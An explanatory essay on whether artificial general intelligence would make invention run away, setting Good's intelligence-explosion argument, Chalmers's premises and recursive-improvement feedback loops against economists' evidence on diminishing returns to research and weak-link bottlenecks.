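# Artificial general intelligence and the pace of invention: the case for runaway acceleration and its limits

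## The argument and the three answers to it

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), often called "true AI" in older writing, is a computer system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do, including research. A chess program can only play chess, but a general AI could do a company's accounts one month and learn laboratory work the next. Because building better computers and AI is itself research, people have argued since the early days of computing that such a machine would improve its own successors, and that invention would then accelerate far beyond what human researchers could manage.

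Alan Turing came close to the idea in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes him as expecting that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The version people still repeat came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was obedient enough to explain how they could control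 it. Later writers often leave off this proviso.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine in the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave a later date but described the same mechanism, in which greater-than-human intelligence would make progress much faster, including the creation of still more intelligent machines at ever shorter intervals. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

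### Four premises

Good's paragraph moves quickly, and "unquestionably" has a lot to carry. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. People can build machines able to do research, and will do so fairly soon.
2. The owners of these machines can copy them and run them in large numbers.
3. The added research effort speeds up AI progress enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.
4. Faster AI progress becomes faster invention in general.

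Being able to do research is a much lower bar than the one Good set, which was to outdo everyone at everything. A machine about as good as a competent AI researcher would be enough, if there were enough copies of it. It may not even have to be general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. In its model, better AI improves AI research only through the narrow capabilities.

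Copying is the least contentious step, since anyone who has trained a model can run as many instances as they have chips for. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so this computing power could supply a workforce of about 20 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues say their figure could be about ten times too high or too low. They also assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do, which nobody can check until one exists. The estimate also doesn't show whether 20 million copies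 of one researcher would be as useful as 20 million different researchers.

The premise that acceleration would sustain itself relies most heavily on Good's word "unquestionably" and has the least support. Suppose each machine does design a better one, as Good assumed. The first designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the next manages 5 per cent, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good needed a reason to think that the gains would not shrink like this, and his paragraph doesn't give one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the missing assumption, the "proportionality thesis". This is the claim that a given increase in the intelligence of the designer yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it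 can design. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if some step in the loop becomes a bottleneck.

The last premise, that an intelligence explosion would speed up technology in general, is easy to miss. Yudkowsky insists that the explosion and the general speed-up are different theses, and either could happen without the other. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy full of software copies of human brains, none of them cleverer than a person, and found that it would double in a matter of months. Conversely, AI might improve very fast while clinical trials and factory construction took as long as ever. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments,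 supply chains and regulation take time.

### The terms

The *pace of invention* is how fast new, usable technology appears. If a washing-machine company files a hundred patents a year but brings out a noticeably better machine once a decade, its pace of invention is one machine a decade. The distinction between this pace and the volume of research output matters for AI because AI systems most readily produce papers, patents and lines of code, which are also easy to count.

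*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. If a removal firm hires 10 per cent more movers, buys no more vans and moves 4 per cent more furniture, the elasticity of its output to labour is about 0.4. Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly each step in a chain of causes affects the next, and runaway growth depends on whether a certain combination of them exceeds one.

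*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, by 2026 better methods had cut the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text equally well by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. Algorithmic efficiency is the part of AI progress that needs no new chips, so machine researchers could advance it soonest.

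Savings can illustrate several kinds of growth. If someone puts £100 under the mattress every year, the total grows steadily, but by a smaller percentage each year. Money in an account at a fixed rate of interest grows exponentially. At 5 per cent it doubles about every fourteen years, however large it gets. If a bank instead raised the interest rate in proportion to the balance, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. With a first doubling of ten years, the next would take five and the one after that two and a half, and the balance would grow towards infinity as the twentieth year approached. Mathematicians call the point at which a curve reaches infinity at a finite date a *singularity*. (Vinge used the word more loosely, for a point past which existing models of the world stop working.) Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.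 If the interest rate rises by one percentage point every year, for example, the balance is still finite on any given date.

"Runaway", in the precise sense, means *self-sustaining acceleration*. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the state in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute. The condition about outside inputs is essential because AI companies have been rapidly hiring people and buying chips, which could speed up progress even if the acceleration were not self-sustaining.

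### Two senses of "intelligence explosion"

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" causes the most confusion, because two papers from September 2026 define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean AI capability going to infinity in finite time, like the balance at the imaginary bank. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Chalmers had earlier used the term in *The Singularity* for a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. His definition specifies the level that intelligence reaches but describes the speed only as rapid.

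Chan and colleagues accept that progress must eventually run into computational and physical limits, and that the equations that yield infinite progress break down before progress becomes infinite. Proving that AI capability cannot become infinite therefore doesn't refute their claim, which is about how much progress happens before those limits take effect.

They also treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone, but it isn't sufficient. Progress that accelerates very slightly, or that accelerates for a single quarter and then stalls, would meet the definition for a while without compressing years of advances into months. The looser sense is more useful for an argument about the real world because it describes something that could happen and that people could recognise if it did.

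### Three answers

One answer to Good's argument is that invention could run away. People who give this answer accept all four premises, at least as serious possibilities. Good and Vinge were confident, but Chan and colleagues, writing more recently, are more guarded. They say preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, and they describe that evidence as mixed and in places indirect.

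Others hold that invention would speed up, but only within limits. They can accept that vast numbers of machine researchers are coming and still deny that the acceleration would sustain itself. They cite diminishing returns and weak links, which are necessary steps that do not get faster. For example, a restaurant that doubles its cooks but keeps its single oven will not serve twice as many roasts. Some also dispute that faster AI progress would lead to faster invention in other fields, where there are more weak links.

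"Bounded" can describe a wide range of outcomes. Yudkowsky illustrates the range with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. A reactor's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. In Chicago the figure was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes; in a bomb it is around 2.3. He then sorts opinions about AI by an equivalent number, the return on putting gains in intelligence back into making more intelligence. If the number is below one, the result is a "fizzle", in which millions of artificial John von Neumanns get only slightly more done than one, because the easy discoveries have gone. If it is a little above one, the result is a "combustion", a view he attributes to Hanson without Hanson's confirmation. Machines gradually take over more of the world's thinking, and the economy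 eventually doubles every year or even every month. He uses "explosion" only for numbers well above one.

The fizzle and the combustion both count as bounded, but they have almost nothing else in common. In the combustion, the *rate* of growth has a limit. The stock of inventions keeps multiplying, so the word "bounded" might understate the change for people living through it.

The remaining answer disputes the words "fairly soon" and holds that general AI is too far off for the question to be urgent. People who give this answer point to what present systems cannot do, and often to the lack of an agreed account of what intelligence is. Good thought that designing his machine would first require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both. Vinge was confident in his prediction but described how it might be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most people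 believed, which could leave the computers of 1993 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The computing power used to train AI models has not levelled off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though that growth reflects heavier spending as well as better chips.

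The "far off" and "bounded" answers are compatible, since someone can believe that general AI is a long way away and that it will speed things up by a limited amount when it comes. Someone could also expect general AI soon and still expect a bounded result. Chalmers defended another combination. As Prinz (2013) reports his view, human-level AI may take centuries to arrive, and machines beyond the human level would follow within decades, which is an explosion by the standards of human history.

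So a good deal of the evidence bears on only one of the two questions. If a model completes longer research tasks than its predecessor, an early date for general AI becomes more likely, but this does not show whether returns to research diminish. The questions are connected in one way. AI systems that fall well short of general AI can already help with AI research, and if the feedback from that help is strong, general AI will arrive sooner. Anyone who thinks general AI is far off is therefore also assuming that this feedback is weak or that it is improving something other than what general AI requires.

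## The case that copyable machine researchers would make invention run away

The case for runaway invention begins with copying. The owner of a merely competent machine researcher could duplicate it, which no employer can do with a person.

### What a machine researcher has that a person lacks

A human physicist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and each additional one takes just as long. A company has to train a model only once, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues, and each extra copy then needs only the computing power to run it. The supply of machine researchers can therefore grow as fast as companies can buy chips or find ways to run the model with less computing power.

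Machines can also think faster than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine one that spends the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered only five years ago. Speed helps most when the work can't be divided among more researchers. If every step of a proof depends on the one before, adding a thousand mathematicians will do little to speed it up, but one mathematician who thinks a thousand times as fast will finish in a thousandth of the time.

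A machine could also stay on one problem for longer than a person can. People get tired and retire, and doctoral students tend to leave at about the time they become productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Einstein reached general relativity partly by working on a single problem for many years, and suggest that a machine could spend thousands of consecutive human lifetimes on one. This is the most hypothetical of the advantages. They concede that the best systems of early 2025 fell short on complex problems that take a long time, and extra time would be of little use to a system that can't keep track of its work for more than a day.

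What one copy learns can pass to all the others. A model's skills are stored in a very long list of numbers, its weights, and when a company improves the weights, every copy it starts from then on has the improvement. People can't share skills this way, so every generation of students has to learn calculus again. But a copy that discovers something during a job generally loses it when the job ends, unless it leaves notes or the company trains the model on a record of the work. Training of roughly this kind already succeeds in mathematics and coding, where Chan and colleagues describe models generating their own attempts at problems and learning from whether the attempts succeed.

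Evolution shaped the human brain for survival, and people do science with the general reasoning ability that resulted, whereas companies can train machines specifically for research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. By their estimate, experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of researchers' time to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. The comparison somewhat overstates AlphaFold's advantage because, as they acknowledge, experiments also reveal details that its predictions leave out, but no hiring programme could have supplied that many hours of work.

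### The headcount

Chan and colleagues get their figure of about 20 million machine researchers for OpenAI from a single division:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The top number is how many tokens OpenAI could generate if all the computing power it has for running models went into research. The bottom number is about how many tokens models generated on average in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems that human experts have also attempted. Chan and colleagues count such a run as a day's work. With their tenfold margin of error either way, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers. Their claim that one developer could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers corresponds to the low end of that range.

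Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) had worked out the method in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. They were more cautious about the result, calling it a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they counted only work on tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues go much further in their assumption about what it takes to run an expert-level system. Their figure of half a million tokens is the amount the models used in a run, which may be much less than they would have needed to match a person's full day of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the best systems of early 2025 matched the experts on RE-Bench only up to a time limit of about four hours.

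The argument holds even if the estimate is much too high, however. If an expert-level system needed a hundred times as much computing power for a day's work, and OpenAI reserved nine-tenths of its capacity for paying customers, the 20 million researchers would shrink to 20,000. That is still more than the thousands that the leading companies employ.

A bigger worry is that a headcount ignores how able each researcher is. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player of the time, played a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this game to show that a gain in ability can be worth more than an enormous gain in numbers. Twenty million competent researchers might therefore achieve less than we would expect from their number, but a somewhat better model might also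 be worth more than millions of extra copies of the old one.

The workforce would also keep growing. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once machines do all of the work, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the workforce a hundredfold over months or years. They note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base the calculation on the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware rather than better software.

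### From "more intelligent" to "better at making intelligence"

A huge workforce could give AI research one large push and no more. For progress to run away, the machines have to keep producing better machines, and the most careful argument that they would is still the one Chalmers published in 2010. It has three premises:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
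2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

All three premises apply only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A nuclear war might stop them, or people might decide not to build the next machine. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a lack of willingness, either in people or in the machines themselves.

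Chalmers has two arguments for human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Neither argument helps much in predicting when this will happen. In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

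He relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, to get from there to machines beyond any human. Biological reproduction isn't extendible because, as he points out, getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain is still a simulation of an average brain. But if people reach human-level AI through machine learning, they can then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This premise looks rather better now than it did in 2010, since today's leading systems are products of machine learning.

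The last premise, the jump to superintelligence, depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent designers can build proportionately more intelligent machines. Good left this assumption unstated, and Chalmers's evidence for it is thin. He compares Turing with an average human and says that a relatively small difference in design ability was enough for one to design a computer and the other nothing of importance. But Turing had also studied mathematical logic, which most people haven't, so intelligence doesn't explain the whole difference. A single comparison also can't show that the gains would continue over many generations of machines.

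The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. If four machines, each designed by the one before, score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some scale, each new machine scores twice as high as its designer. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, so the proportional gains shrink with each generation and the thesis is false. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to scales that match people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. But people probably have no useful intuitions about how much more intelligent one superhuman machine is than another.

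Chalmers can make the thesis less demanding in two ways. First, it only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, machines that improve by 10 per cent each generation will get there in 49 generations, and the argument survives if the thesis fails after that. Second, the thesis can be about any ability, as long as machines that have more of it are proportionately better at building machines that have it. Programming might be such an ability. This version is much easier to test, since people can measure how well a machine programs. Its weakness is that programming ability might increase rapidly without the ability to cure diseases or run a factory increasing too. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and he suspects that enough abilities increase together for an explosion to be interesting.

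Prinz objects that if the argument were sound, the singularity would already have happened. This objection seems hasty, because Chalmers's argument starts with a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and nobody has built one.

The argument so far leaves open how long each generation takes. Chalmers treats that as a separate idea, the "speed explosion", which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips, and chips double in speed for every two years of work the designers put in. The designers run on the new chips, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the speed goes to infinity within four years. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed. The designers would have to wait for factories to make their chips long before they reached those physical limits.

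### Three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, account for such waits by dividing the feedback into three loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips and, together with robots, build more chips. They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts efficiency gains from better software as extra computing power.

| Loop | Work that machines take over | Main delay | Rough odds that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
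|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, and mining the materials | Years, to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

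A loop accelerates if doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out. Chip production is the loop most likely to do this, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also get slightly better at it, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. Chip production is also the slowest loop, and probably the last that machines will take over.

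The percentages are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The one for software comes from estimates of past returns to research effort, which vary widely. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), by the same three authors, gives the analysis behind all of them. They call it a rough research note, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Estimates of how much room is left for improvement are even rougher. For software, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ basic computing operations. If the first AI to match top humans takes 10²⁹ operations to train, software could improve 100,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as a brain. They guess that a further ten-millionfold improvement is possible beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. In recent years, each thousandfold increase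 in effective compute has produced a jump in ability about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the software loop would have room for about four such jumps.

Whatever the exact numbers, the division into loops makes the case for a runaway harder to refute, because the loops add to one another. If the software loop can't sustain acceleration by itself, a runaway is still possible but would have to include hardware. Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and 90 per cent for all three loops. In their "gradual" scenario, software and chip design can't sustain acceleration, and AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It then speeds up as robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold over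 a period of months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the other two loops.

Davidson's central estimate for software is less dramatic than the rapid scenario. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, in March 2025 he thought the loop would most likely pack three years of AI progress into one, and might pack in as many as ten.

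### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to show that faster progress in AI would speed up invention in general. They argue that the world would more likely than not see a century's worth of technological progress in the ten years starting roughly when AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers together. They think AI is likely to reach that point within two decades. To illustrate the pace, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926, the first atomic bomb goes off about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the moon in 1929.

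The calculation uses a standard economic model of how research produces technology:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that ten times as many researchers make less than ten times as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent −2.4 means that further progress gets harder as technology advances. Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, so in the model technology grows in the long run by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. At that rate, the level of technology rises about three and a half times in a century.

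To fit this into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump by a factor of about 21.5, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Together, the jump and ten years of growth raise research effort about 620-fold, or roughly a doubling every year.

Human researchers obviously can't do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that machine researchers could do it easily, because they estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. (They call this 600 times faster than human growth, since a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 per cent and human effort grows by 4.)

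The tenfold fall in cost is the less certain of the two inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on prices, which fell from $20 to about four cents per million tokens in under three years for models at least as good as GPT-3.5. A theoretical calculation in one of their footnotes suggests that halving the running cost takes a fourfold improvement in effective training compute. At present rates of improvement, costs would then fall only about threefold a year, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold instead of 25-fold. That is still far more than the doubling they need. Even their conservative scenario, with no software loop and no further growth in training runs, gives fivefold growth a year. Over ten years that multiplies research effort by about ten million, enough in the model for more than three hundred years of progress.

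Research also needs laboratories and drug trials, which more thinking can't replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. One of their reasons why this should be enough is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. This works only because they count scientific and intellectual advances as technological progress. If invention means new technology that people can use, a century of mathematics in ten years would count for much less. They are more convincing when they argue that abundant thinking would improve experiments. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the right ones and analysing the results.

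Their most damaging concession, in another footnote, concerns a version of the model suggested by Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. A ten-millionfold increase in research effort then raises the growth of technology to just under 20 per cent a year, which is still above the 15 per cent that this version needs to fit a century of progress into a decade. But that result doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. When it does, they admit, the case "no longer seems clear".

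### The argument from history

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that few people would deny that more researchers produce more research, other things being equal. One paper they cite in support, the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), applies this idea to the whole of human history. Kremer assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Ten million people will then have ten times as many ideas as one million. For most of history, better technology led to larger populations rather than richer ones, so more people produced more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. On these assumptions, a population's percentage growth rate rises as the population gets larger. Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years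 and found that it fitted fairly well until the second half of the twentieth century.

He also found something close to a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the largest landmass with room for the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

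The feedback weakened when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so further inventions no longer led to more inventors. Machine researchers could restore it, because a company can use the proceeds of an invention to run more of them. Denain and colleagues observe that companies can double the number of AI chips each year, which is impossible with the human population.

Robin Hanson (2008), in *Economics of the Singularity*, described the same history as a series of separate modes of growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years once they had industry. Growth therefore became nearly 300 times faster with farming, and then 60 times faster again with industry. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time from 15 years to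 somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such a change.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the population figures for most of this period are too unreliable to support Kremer's theory. Many of the early figures, such as those for 5000 BC, are little better than guesses because nobody took a census. We can't tell from them whether growth sped up smoothly as the population rose, as the theory predicts, or stayed slow for thousands of years and then jumped. If it jumped, the causes may have been particular to farming and industry and had little to do with how many people there were to have ideas.

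Hanson's account allows for jumps, but his doubling times for the distant past depend on the same sort of estimates, and he extrapolates from only two changes. Kremer's comparison of the separated landmasses relies much less on ancient population estimates, but it covers only a handful of places, which differed in crops and animals as well as size.

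## The case that invention would speed up but not run away

More researchers have not brought faster growth over the past century, whatever effect extra people had over the million years Kremer studied. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort in the United States has risen by a factor of about 23 since the 1930s. Yet average income has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electric light, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that all these inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 per cent.

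People who expect a large but bounded gain from AI think machine researchers would face the same obstacles as human researchers. Ideas get harder to find, and thinking is only part of the work.

### Harder ideas

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage improvement divided by the number of people working to improve it. They estimated that number from research budgets and the pay of skilled workers. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, so its yearly improvement has hardly changed, but the number of people working on it has grown more than eighteenfold. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity falls by 6.8 per cent a year, a rate that halves it every ten years.

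Research productivity has fallen outside chips too. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by about 5 per cent a year in seed research for maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat. The fall was similar for cancer and heart disease, where they measured progress by the years of life that better treatment saved.

The word "harder" is open to dispute, though. A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips have gone through about 25 doublings in density since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added roughly 32 million times as much density as the first. An eighteenfold increase in researchers seems modest by comparison.

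The chip figures also fit a runaway better than people who cite them tend to notice. They imply that each doubling of chip density took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. If each doubling let a company run twice as many machine researchers, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the number needed. Other technologies look less favourable to a runaway. One that improves by 2 per cent a year while research productivity falls by 5 per cent needs five to six times as many researchers for each doubling as for the one before. So diminishing returns can stop a runaway, but whether they do depends on how steeply returns diminish in AI research itself, which we can't learn from data on crops.

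### Weak links

The other obstacle would remain even if ideas were easy to find. Suppose that a letter takes one day to write and one day to deliver. Someone who learns to write instantly will halve the total time, and no further improvement in writing can shorten it. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

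1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. When *k* is unlimited, the term s/k disappears and only the slow part, 1 − s, still takes any time.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A machine that does half of a researcher's work can at most double the pace, however clever it is, because the researcher still has to do the other half. Once that remaining work takes up most of the time, making the machine cleverer hardly helps. Giving it more of the work helps far more. Raising its share from nothing to 90 per cent multiplies the maximum pace by ten, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten again.

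The usual reply, that the slow share of the work shrinks as automation spreads, is right. People can also reorganise the work to avoid a slow step, as they did when they switched from letters to email. But the steps that remain are often the ones that were hardest to automate. In slides for a talk on *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005.

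He also recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans was only one part of their job.

### An economy made of weak links

Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured the falling productivity of research, has done the most to base a forecast on weak links. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he accepts that machines may eventually do everything people can do and that growth could well accelerate as a result, but he expects the acceleration to be slow. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

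Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the formal version. Their main assumption concerns the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, tasks are like the parts of a car, and a thousand spare wheels won't replace a missing engine. When it is one or more, unlimited output from a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, total output rises by a factor of

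(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, and this becomes the weak-link formula with *k* unlimited.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, infinite free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. If σ is 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti use half of all labour to represent work that could be done remotely at a computer. That work accounts for a third of the economy, and an infinite free supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, because the other two-thirds would limit the gain.

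These numbers are surprisingly small, and they are sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.75, the gain from automating the same third of the economy is more than threefold. The calculation also covers only the tasks that people do now, so it leaves out the new uses that anyone with unlimited software would presumably find for it.

National income is also not the same as the pace of invention. Conversable Economist notes that AI might help researchers make faster progress against cancer or Alzheimer's disease, and that such gains could matter more than any effect on economic growth. Few people would be disappointed if the economy grew by 3 per cent a year while medicine advanced five times as fast as it does now.

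#### How quickly the slow share shrinks

The calculations so far unrealistically assume that the set of automated tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti therefore estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in an industry and judge when each one became automated, a method they call "heroic". By this measure, people did about two-thirds of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about a fifth in 2023. The human share fell by around 1.7 per cent a year, halving about every forty years.

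Most of the benefit from machines has come from using them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people improved at their actual rates, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. With a lower σ of 0.1, the figure falls to 57 per cent. Weak links would have limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks.

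They then simulate the future with a model that includes the feedback Good had in mind. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to better machines, which automate more tasks, including research tasks. In one version, where AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without any acceleration.

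In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In Jones's slides, which use slightly newer figures, growth then reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

So Jones expects a bounded gain for the next few decades, but not necessarily for ever. He sums this up in his slides: "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Growth explodes if machines take over every task. But if a few per cent of tasks can never be automated, it eventually sinks to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. In the version of the model based on past patterns, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so a decade or two of economic data would not show which one we were in.

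Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Optimists can still accept that weak links exist. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds much of Jones's thinking sensible but still expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

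Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply more formally in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Together, these two feedbacks can overcome diminishing returns even where neither could alone. They ran a simple simulation in which machines do all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and it reached a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

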